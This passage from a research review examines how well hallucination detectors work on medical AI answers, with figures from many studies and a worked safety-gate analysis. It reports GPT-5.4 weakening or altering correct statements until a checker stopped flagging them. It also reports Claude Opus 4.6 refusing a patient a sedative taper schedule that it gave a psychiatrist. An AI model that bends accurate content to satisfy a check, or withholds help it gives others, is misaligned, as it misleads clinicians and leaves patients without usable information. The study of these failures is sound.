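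Automatic correction can also do more good than harm when many flags are wrong, provided that rewriting a true statement usually leaves it true. GPT-5.4's rewrites fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations and made another 8 more defensible by toning them down. The rewrites also turned 15 of the 101 other distinct flagged statements into errors. In all 15 cases, the checker had rejected a correct statement and GPT-5.4 had changed it to meet the objection. Correction removed more than twice as many errors as it created by changing correct statements, although only 37% of the distinct flagged statements were false.

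When the rewriting stopped, the checker still flagged 76 statements in the final answers. Of these, 27 were false alarms and 49 were real errors, spread over 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). The rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

The paper describes this as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but it compares a count of false statements (284) with a count of answers (32). The number of false statements fell from 284 to 49, or by 83%. The 1.7% also covers only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. If the estimated 452 false statements that it accepted at the start stayed in the answers, the total fell from about 736 to about 501, or by roughly a third. That is still useful for less than two US cents per checked answer, but it leaves far more errors than a reader would expect from the 1.7% figure.

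### Tests with planted errors

Auditing real flags is slow, so many researchers plant errors and count how many a detector finds. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known medical test of this kind, with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs based on biomedical research papers. A language model used each question, its right answer and the supporting text to write a similar but wrong answer. Three other models then tried to tell the two answers apart. An item counted as hard if the wrong answer fooled all three, and as easy if it fooled only one.

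The researchers then showed models one answer at a time and asked whether it was hallucinated. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o with the supporting text | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Nine smaller general models, average | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.412 |
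| The same nine with the supporting text | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.716 |

The score of 0.625 on hard items is lower than the 0.67 a detector would get by flagging everything if half of the answers were false, as the precision figures of the weakest models suggest. The smaller models' scores on hard items partly reflect the design, because the nine models tested include the three that an item had to fool to count as hard. The supporting text helped a great deal, but it was the passage behind the right answer, and a verifier in a hospital has to find its own passages. When models could also reply "not sure", GPT-4o's overall F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 34% of the items.

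MedHallu cannot show whether hallucinations predict wrong answers, because all its hallucinated answers were written to be wrong. It has no right answers with invented details, and it counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. Some of the hallucinated answers are true statements. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how penicillin treats strep throat and the hallucinated answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria", which is correct but incomplete. In another, the model answers a question about vitamin C and sepsis with accurate general facts about vitamin C. Answers that misread the question in this way make up 76% of the set, and a detector that checked only whether each sentence was true could miss many of them.

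Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B's hallucination rate fell from 31% to 0.3% in their work on CHECK, a system that combines a database check with a classifier. The rate fell because the model was given more information, not because CHECK flagged errors. The model hallucinated in 31% of its answers when it saw only the title of a clinical trial, and in 0.3% when the researchers gave it a curated summary of the trial. Llama 3.3 70B had also written the summaries, and it judged the answers against the same collection. The experiment shows that a model answers well from a good summary, but it gives little evidence of how well CHECK finds errors.

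CHECK's classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions, measured against the judge's verdicts, and also scored 0.95 at separating right answer options from wrong ones on MedQA exam questions. The results for GPT-4o's own exam answers are closer to what a doctor would see. The researchers sorted these answers into ten equal groups by predicted risk. In the three safest groups, more than 96% of the answers were right. In the four riskiest, between 70% and 87% were still right, so a flag on any of those groups would have been correct at most 30% of the time. The ranking was good enough to identify where extra computing was worthwhile. When GPT-4o answered only the riskiest 40% of questions another 12 times and took a majority vote, its total score rose from 90.9% to 92.1%.

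Ye and colleagues tested CuraView, their checker for discharge summaries, on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, after another model had planted errors in the text. When CuraView flagged a statement as contradicting the patient's record, it was right 76.5% of the time (precision), and it caught 90.9% of the statements that did contradict the record (recall). Two simpler checkers using the same records had a precision of 50 to 52%, though the researchers scored them on a broader set of errors.

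CuraView also checked 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, an open medical model, with no planted errors. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of them as invented facts. In the planted test, it had identified invented facts worse than any other type of error, with an F1 of 0.11. No physician reviewed the 45 flags, so the number of correct ones is unknown.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) at Suki AI, which sells software for drafting clinical notes, compared the two for a different fault, text in the wrong section of a note. Their checks found 54% to 100% of the sentences they had moved or inserted, depending on the type of misplacement. In the original versions of the same set of notes, the checks found only 13% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as misplaced, and 24% of their flags were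 right. The clinicians often objected to something vaguer than one moved sentence, such as a plan that belonged in the assessment.

### Flags in drafted notes

Abridge, another developer of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* that its detector catches 97% of unsupported claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The test set covers more than 10,000 realistic consultations and includes claims that Abridge altered to make them unsupported.

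The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the 97% doesn't show how often a flag is right. Suppose a note has 50 statements, one of them false. A detector that catches 97% of errors and also flags 2% of true statements would raise about one false alarm per note, and roughly half of its flags would be right. If it flagged 10% of true statements instead, it would raise about five false alarms per note, and only one flag in six would be right. Abridge says a second system can dismiss a flag as a false alarm before the doctor sees the note, but doesn't say how often this happens.

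Gupta and colleagues tested a checker based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 40 reference notes from a public collection. Three clinicians divided the notes among themselves and labelled all 1,878 sentences without seeing the checker's output. By their labels, the checker found 86% of the hallucinated sentences, but only 21% of its flags were correct.

An adjudicator then reviewed every disagreement and sided with the checker so often that the number of sentences labelled as hallucinated rose from 44 to 102. Precision rose to 57%, which is an upper limit because the adjudicator could see the checker's verdicts. The clinicians had evidently overlooked real errors. When another clinician relabelled ten of the notes, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.41). Most of the remaining false alarms were normal clinical shorthand, such as a standard phrase for an unremarkable examination.

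Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report enough figures to work out precision for five kinds of summary. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5-mini scored each sentence for support. A stronger model, GPT-5, supplied the labels.

| Source of the summary | Hallucinated sentences | Sentences flagged | Recall | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 28% |
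| Hospital stays | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% |
| Radiology findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 22% |
| Discharge records | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 36% |
| Biomedical articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 49% |

The precision figures are approximate because the published percentages are averages over slightly different sets of documents. Bedi and colleagues chose thresholds that favour recall, which lowered precision but caught 83 to 95% of the hallucinated sentences. At these thresholds, a consultation note received about four flags, of which one was right.

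Precision also depends on how the checker's instructions define an error. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a model check notes from 100 consultations under two definitions. When it had to flag everything not said explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%, so at most about 30% of the model's flags can have matched a human label. The extra flags included reasonable inferences. For example, if a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, a doctor may write down a suspected ulcer that nobody mentioned.

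The checker's rate fell to 9.1% when the researchers instructed it to accept such inferences and gave it access to medical reference data. The researchers, who work for the developer Augnito, describe this as near parity with human judgement. But the checker and the annotators could have similar averages while flagging different statements.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same evidence and changed only the instruction. They had collected possible errors of all kinds, including omissions, in notes from three commercial products, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed 1,295 of these possible errors. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% under the first instruction to 96.5%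 under the second.

In the full study, a panel of models applied the strict standard, and clinicians who didn't know the verdicts then reviewed a sample. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had upheld. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors, although these were drawn from candidates that the panel had rated as important. A strict instruction can therefore make nearly every flag correct, but it can also discard real errors.

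Flags seem most reliable when the comparison is narrow. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes a checker that looks for facts a model has added while rewording a medical reply. Two machine-learning scientists confirmed 83.6% of its flags. They only had to compare two versions of the reply, which takes less clinical judgement than deciding whether a diagnosis is a fair inference.

Some published precision figures measure how often a checker is right when it accepts a statement, not when it flags one. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports that its checker was right 89% of the time when it labelled a statement "supported". The paper's results for 3,786 statements imply that the checker was right only about 57% of the time when it labelled one "unsupported", the verdict that would raise a flag.

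These precision figures cover only what a text contains, except for those from Fox and colleagues, which also include omissions. The best checkers in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) detected only 25 to 37% of planted omissions.

### Supported by the source, but false

A verifier checks whether a statement agrees with a source, but the source can be wrong. Abridge gives the example of a patient who says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. Its system changes the draft note to Lexapro because the transcript supports that. If the patient had not corrected himself, the system would have treated "Prozac" as directly supported and not flagged it, even though he takes Lexapro. Checking the note against the pharmacy record could reveal the mistake.

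If a doctor recommends an outdated dose during a consultation, a note that accurately records it is faithful even though the dose is wrong. A 97% detection rate for unsupported claims therefore does not measure how many medically wrong statements a detector catches.

An unsupported statement can also be true. Abridge's paper describes a consultation about metformin and blood sugar tests in which nobody says "diabetes", and treats the use of that word in the note as a reasonable inference. In the cardiology audit, the checker flagged the 50 statements that were right according to another source because it had access only to the guideline passages. During correction, GPT-5.4 typically weakened such statements until the checker stopped flagging them, so the answers lost accurate content.

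A flag counted as a false alarm can still be useful. Gupta and colleagues counted six flags as false alarms because the errors came from speech recognition or speaker labelling, not from the model that wrote the note. One of these flags concerned a nonexistent 4 mg dose of the diuretic Lasix, which a doctor would want flagged whichever program caused the error.

### From a flagged statement to the whole answer

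A doctor usually wants to know whether to trust a whole answer, which may contain many statements. In the cardiology study, a flagged statement had a 47% chance of being false and an accepted one about a 3% chance. If an answer has eight statements with independent errors and the checker flags one, the chance that the answer contains at least one false statement is about 58%. If the checker flags none, the chance is still about 23%, because each accepted statement could be false. The miss rate is uncertain, so that second figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

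Rejecting every answer with a flagged statement would penalise long answers. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true statements, an answer with seven true statements has about a 13% chance of a false alarm, and a note with 47 has about a 61% chance. Gupta and colleagues saw this effect in notes that doctors had received. At least one hallucination flag appeared in 86% of the 1,446 notes, so having a flag hardly distinguished one note from another. Using the share of flagged statements instead is too lenient on long answers, because a single wrong dose among 50 statements is only 2% of them.

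One solution is to set the threshold by document. Bedi and colleagues used documents with known errors to find the threshold that raised the fewest flags while keeping the expected share of documents with a missed hallucination at or below 15%. On new documents, the share was between 6% and 13%. This method limits how many documents contain an overlooked error, as judged by GPT-5's labels, but the doctor still has to read the flagged sentences and decide whether they matter.

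A false statement matters to the extent that the answer's conclusion depends on it. An answer that gives 175 beats per minute as the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode is factually wrong, but the error changes the classification only for episodes between 170 and 175. For a patient with a rate of 190, the conclusion is the same. Masimov and colleagues counted false statements but did not report how many of them changed the advice, so their figures are not rates of wrong answers.

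Readers should therefore check a flagged statement first. If it is false, they can correct it and see whether the conclusion still follows. When a recommendation depends on a flagged dose, allergy or eligibility threshold, no one should use any of the answer until someone has checked that detail. When the flag is on a background remark, correcting or deleting the remark is enough.

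## Which wrong answers raise no signal?

Reading the flagged statements first helps only when the detector has flagged the error. Some wrong answers regularly pass because they lack what the detector measures. A detector that checks whether repeated answers differ will miss an error the model makes every time, and one that checks whether each sentence is true may miss an answer that leaves out an urgent test.

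### The same wrong answer every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning every time it answers a question. They had each model answer each question once at a temperature of 0 and 15 more times at 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if the other 15 all had the same meaning. The questions covered general science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA), not medicine.

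In one example, a model gave aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the right answer is magnesium. The researchers found web articles with the same mistake, so the model may have learned it in training. In another example, a model gave the new moon instead of the full moon as the phase when the earth is between the moon and the sun. It seems to have confused two closely related ideas.

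The researchers tested detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing self-consistent errors with errors that varied between attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on varying ones. The table gives averages over the four models and both question sets.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
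| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the set it was trained on | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, tested on the other set | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has no disagreement to measure. The AUROC can even fall below 0.5, since right answers sometimes vary. If every wrong answer had an entropy of 0 and 20% of the right answers had a higher entropy, the AUROC would be 0.40. The results for the other signals are more informative because the definition doesn't make them fail. All of them, including the probes, did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output.

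Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. In the larger models, varying errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of all mistakes. This could help explain why, at a fixed threshold, the radiology filter caught a smaller share of GPT-4.1's errors than of GPT-4o's.

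*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to 0. Its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

### Unanimous errors on medical exams

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, looked for the same problem in medicine. They used a system in which a model answers a multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts and the model answers again, for up to eight rounds. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the same answer all eight times in the first round.

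| Question set | Questions with eight identical answers | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

Agreement was still a useful sign of a correct answer on MedQA, where 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 58.2% of the answers the model settled on in the fourth round. But on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, about four in five unanimous answers were wrong.

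The MedQA figure is 100 wrong answers out of 746. The paper's risk figures imply an overall error rate of about 22%, which would make these 100 answers roughly a third of the system's MedQA errors. A rule that flagged every question with first-round disagreement would miss all 100.

How often unanimous answers are wrong depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. The study didn't test larger models or free-text questions. A multiple-choice question allows only a few different answers, so unanimous errors may be less common in free text.

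*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a related pattern for a different kind of consistency, which is how steadily a model applies a medical concept across related prompts. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The finding may therefore help a hospital choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to check.

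### Getting a second opinion

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Qwen2.5 7B made 952 such errors on the science questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 151 of those questions (16%). Qwen2.5 14B, a model from the same family, did so on 273 (29%). On the trivia questions, the overlap was 5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 14% for Qwen2.5 14B.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, recorded the second model's activations, and trained another probe on them. The final score combines the two probes:

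score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and 0.5 worked well with every second model tested. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were tested on a different question set from the one used in training, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Larger second models and models from another family helped most. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B on trivia rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Detection of varying errors also improved slightly.

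Like any probe, the second model's probe requires an open model and training answers already marked right or wrong. If the answer came from a closed chatbot, only the second model's probe would be available. The researchers did not test the method on medical questions.

Wang and colleagues tried a different remedy that uses the same model but gives it new evidence. When all eight answers agree, the model writes search queries to find evidence against its answer. It then answers eight more times with access to the retrieved texts. The researchers expected the model to keep an answer based on knowledge more often than one based on a misconception.

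On the first three question sets in the table, the majority answer changed for 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. The retrieved texts caused most of the changes. On MedQA, telling the model to challenge its answer without giving it any texts changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant texts changed 1% of the wrong ones.

Most wrong answers still did not change when the researchers supplied the opposing evidence with a neutral instruction. On MedQA, 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the right ones (3.6%) changed, so roughly a third of the changed answers had been wrong. A finer score, the share of the eight new answers that stayed the same, had an AUROC of 0.64 on MedQA. Checking whether the eight original explanations supported one another raised this to 0.69, and adding token probability raised it to 0.73. The challenge took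 a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original answers.

### Missing content

Hallucination detectors look for false statements, so they miss omissions. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, 286 of the 370 major errors in GPT-4's consultation notes were omissions, so even a perfect hallucination detector would have found only 23% of the major errors. The detectable share may be somewhat higher, because the doctors counted omissions by transcript sentence, and one missing fact can span several sentences.

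Hallucinations and omissions can also move in opposite directions. Between the first and eighth of the study's 18 experiments, a change in GPT-4's instructions reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have concluded that the notes had become worse. In another series of experiments, the researchers rewrote the instructions until major omissions, which a hallucination detector would never have flagged, fell from 61 to 0 across 25 notes.

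Omissions are an even larger part of the problem when a model gives advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, including tests, drugs and follow-up. A model made an error if it omitted an appropriate action or recommended an inappropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

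The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and for a larger share among weaker models. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

These figures probably overstate how often a doctor would be misled. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the researchers point out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one, so nothing prompts the reader to look for what is missing.

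A second model can sometimes add what the first one left out. When Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had one model revise another's recommendations, the results were on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model revised its own. The gain depended on having a strong model do the final review. The second model rewrites the answer instead of flagging it, so it can add a missing test without anyone having detected the omission.

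#### When a model withholds what it knows

Some omissions have nothing to do with uncertainty. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. In all five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give this patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested ways to get a new prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist, the model gave a schedule all five times.

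The model refused the patient every time, so repeated sampling would show agreement. A verifier would find the warnings accurate. Whether the refusal was wrong is debatable, because no guideline supports a ten-day schedule and the reference answer calls the schedule an incomplete emergency measure.

An automatic judge can overlook missing content even when it is instructed to look for it. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 score six models' answers against a physician's list of essential actions. It found at least some harm from omissions in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, using simpler instructions, rated 477 of those (86.6%) as having no such harm.

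Two physicians who followed Gemini's instructions on another sample agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so the disagreement doesn't show that Gemini was a bad judge. The instructions themselves were lenient towards answers that refused but referred the patient to usable help. Physicians checked very few of Claude's scores, so it is unclear how many of the 551 answers had a serious gap. Gringras chose scenarios in which caution conflicts with helpfulness, so the 86.6% doesn't apply to ordinary medical questions.

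A checker that works from a list of expected content is more likely to detect omissions, but someone has to write that list for each type of case. The NOHARM lists took 29 physicians and 12,747 ratings for 100 cases.

### False details in the question

A model can also go wrong because the question contains a mistake. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a fake disease, symptom or test. Depending on the model, 50 to 82% of the responses treated the detail as real and elaborated on it. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from the researchers' hospital system, Mount Sinai, describes confident explanations of conditions that don't exist.

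The researchers then added one line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, and the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. This is a reduction of one third, though Mount Sinai describes it as nearly half.

The study didn't test any detectors, so we don't know whether repeated sampling would reveal these errors. Omar and colleagues found that changing the temperature made no significant difference to the error rate, which suggests the errors aren't just due to chance. But an average of 66% could arise in two different ways. If a model always accepted the invented detail in 66% of cases and never in the rest, its samples for each case would agree and the entropy would be 0. If it accepted the detail in 66% of its attempts at each case, the samples would typically split about two to one, giving an entropy of about 0.64. Asking the same model about each case ten times would show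 which pattern is closer to what happens.

The wording of the question also affects whether semantic entropy flags a wrong answer. If a doctor asks how to treat a disease that doesn't exist, the model may invent a different treatment each time, and entropy would be high. If the doctor asks for a diagnosis and the invented test result is only one of many findings, all ten answers could name the same wrong disease, and entropy would be low.

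A verifier's result would depend on its reference text. If it checked the answer against a patient record that contained the invented detail, it would count the answer as supported. If it used a medical database, it would probably not find the term, but that could also mean the database is incomplete, as with CHECK's coverage gaps. Most detectors score only the answer, so a more direct remedy would be to look up unfamiliar terms in the question before the model answers.

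Questions with invented details are also an easy way to test a detector. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any substantial elaboration on those things was unsupported, so the graders needed no separate answer key for those questions. A hospital could mix similar questions into its own tests and count how many of the false answers the detector flags.

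### Wrong conclusions from known facts

A model may know every fact it needs but still reach the wrong conclusion. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names and a description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a question might ask whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. They also asked about the deciding facts separately to check whether the model knew them.

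Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the questions wrong when it had little time to reason. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about both facts. More reasoning reduced its error rate to 6.2%. GPT-5.2 still got 10.3% wrong at its higher reasoning setting, and in 53% of those cases it had answered both factual questions correctly. The researchers suggest that a strong association from training, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, can outweigh the fact that should decide the answer.

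They tested detectors only on the answers of an older and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 |
| Three detectors based on internal activity | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Evidence check that compared both scientists' profiles | 0.99 |

The evidence check had a large advantage because it received the full profiles of both scientists after the model had answered. When Hu and colleagues gave the newer models the same profiles before they answered, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst got 3.4% wrong. Where such complete evidence is available, giving it to the model before it answers may be simpler.

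A model may have learned that doctors should not give metformin to patients with severe kidney failure, but still recommend it for a patient whose record lists that condition, because the drug is so closely associated with type 2 diabetes. It could give the same recommendation ten times. A verifier that checks statements one by one might confirm that metformin treats diabetes and that the patient has diabetes, then pass the answer. To catch the error, it would have to compare the recommendation with the whole record. In an earlier audit, physicians attributed most of the hallucinations they examined to failures of reasoning, so missing this kind of error could matter in medicine.

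*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this kind of error. It finds the phrase in the question that most affects the model's choice between two answers, neutralises that phrase, and measures how the choice changes. The model tends to switch to the other answer if the phrase was misleading, and to become uncertain if the phrase was the evidence for a right answer. The detector had an AUROC of 0.79 on the same scientist questions with the same Llama model, and 0.91 where the model had learned the deciding facts.

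The method needs two candidate answers and access to the model's internal calculations. It suits errors that depend on one or two phrases. It did less well on mathematical word problems (0.75), where a mistake can occur at any of several steps. SelfCheckGPT and the best of three activity-based detectors reached about 0.8 on those problems, while the other two scored slightly lower than the new method. Tong and colleagues conclude that no type of detector works best for every error, but their tests didn't include medical questions.

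### Outdated or mistaken reference text

An outdated reference text can cause a verifier to accept wrong answers and flag correct ones. If a new guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug but the hospital's database still has the old version, the verifier will accept an answer with the old dose and flag one with the new dose. A doctor who reads the flag can discover that it is a false alarm, but no flag alerts the doctor to the outdated answer. The cardiology audit covered only flagged statements, so the version mismatches it found could not include outdated statements that the verifier had accepted.

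Patient records can contain mistakes as well. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a follow-up by the Mount Sinai group that tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing misinformation. Some prompts were real discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, warned that a model can repeat such a recommendation "as if it were standard care". He added that how a claim is written affects the models' responses more than whether it is correct.

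If a discharge note contains a false recommendation and the model copies it, a verifier that uses the same note as its reference would accept the recommendation. Repeated sampling would also miss the error if the model copies it every time.

### Error types and detectors

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested that kind of detector on that kind of error, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the detector works. Most of the measurements come from general-knowledge questions.

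| Error | Semantic entropy | Probe | Verifier | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | Misses it (measured, including on medical exams) | Detects it less well than varying errors (measured) | Can catch it if the reference covers the point (inferred) | Its internal signals improve detection (measured) |
| Omission | Misses content that is absent every time (inferred) | Misses it unless trained on omissions (inferred) | Misses it when checking only the statements present (inferred) | As a judge, finds 25 to 37% of planted omissions at best (measured) |
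| False detail in the question | Misses it if the model accepts the detail every time (inferred) | Unknown | Misses it if the reference contains the detail (inferred) | May accept the detail too (inferred) |
| Wrong conclusion from known facts | Close to guessing (measured) | AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66 (measured) | Almost perfect with full evidence on both options (measured), but may miss it when checking statements singly (inferred) | Unknown |
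| Outdated or mistaken reference text | Misses it if the model repeats the text every time (inferred) | Unknown | Accepts errors that match the reference (inferred) | Can catch it if it has better information (inferred) |

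## Could the signal work as a safety gate at realistic error rates?

A safety gate releases the answers a detector does not flag, and withholds the flagged ones or sends them to a doctor. Any wrong answer the detector misses is therefore released. The gate also stops some right answers, and how many of these a doctor has to read for each error found depends heavily on how often the model is wrong.

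### One detector at three error rates

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, c its specificity and p the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Wrong answers with a flag make up sp of all answers. Right answers make up 1 − p, and the detector flags 1 − c of them by mistake, which gives (1 − c)(1 − p). The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is therefore

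PPV = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

When Wienholt and colleagues filtered GPT-4o's answers about medical images, s was about 0.77, c was about 0.70 and the error rate p was about 48%. The table shows results for 1,000 answers at different error rates, with s and c unchanged.

| | 48% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 370 of 480 | 39 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Right answers flagged | 156 | 285 | 297 |
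| Total held back | 526 | 324 | 305 |
| Flags that are right | 70% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Error rate among released answers | 23% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

If 5% of answers were wrong, the gate would cut the error rate among released answers to 1.7%. It would withhold 324 of every 1,000 answers, 285 of them right, and still release about 11 wrong ones. A doctor reviewing all the withheld answers would find about one error in every eight. If 1% of answers were wrong, the doctor would find one in every 40.

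The abstract of the same study implies a sensitivity of 0.43 and a specificity of 0.82 for GPT-4.1. If 5% of answers were wrong, such a filter would withhold 193 of every 1,000 answers. Only 11% of the withheld answers would be wrong, as would 3.5% of the released ones. The study's detailed results suggest 0.50 and 0.88 instead. With those values, the filter would withhold 139 answers, of which 18% would be wrong, and 2.9% of the released answers would be wrong.

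The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by s/(1 − c), which for GPT-4o's filter is 0.77/0.30, or about 2.6, at every error rate. If 5% of answers are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to about 1 to 7. For half the flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 19, which requires a specificity of about 96% at the same sensitivity. At an error rate of 1%, the required specificity is about 99.2%.

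A more accurate model therefore makes each flag less likely to be right, even if the detector works as well as before. If a hospital replaced a model that gets 5% of answers wrong with one that gets 1% wrong, the detector would flag almost as many answers (305 instead of 324 per 1,000), but only 8 of the flagged answers would be wrong, instead of 39.

The detector may also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In the study of self-consistent errors, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many that were the same every time. Suppose a model makes 80 varying errors and 20 consistent ones, and the detector catches 90% of the varying errors and 15% of the consistent ones, for a sensitivity of 75%. If a new model makes only 20 varying errors but still makes 20 consistent ones, sensitivity falls to about 53%.

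Realistic error rates cover the table's whole range and go beyond it. In Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from a clinical-software company, 20 models read intake summaries of 900 synthetic patients and decided whether to flag a dangerous condition. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the danger in 1.9% of the serious cases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the large open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the right diagnosis first for only 22.4% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, even with extended reasoning. At that error rate, about 90% of the flags from GPT-4o's filter would correctly identify wrong answers.

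### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold releases fewer answers, and if the detector ranks answers well, a smaller share of those released are wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with clinic notes on children with epilepsy from two Ugandan referral centres. Its system, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, learned local prescribing habits from 50 patients by rewriting its own instructions. It combined predictions from several versions of those instructions into a confidence score for each drug regimen. A prediction counted as right if it matched the doctor's prescription.

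| Cases released | Right, first group | Right, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

In 100 cases from the second group, releasing the most confident half would let through two or three mismatches, compared with 25 if all were released. Specialists would review the other half, and in about 45% of those cases the system would have disagreed with the treating doctor. These flags are right far more often than in the 5% example, partly because a quarter of all the predictions were wrong.

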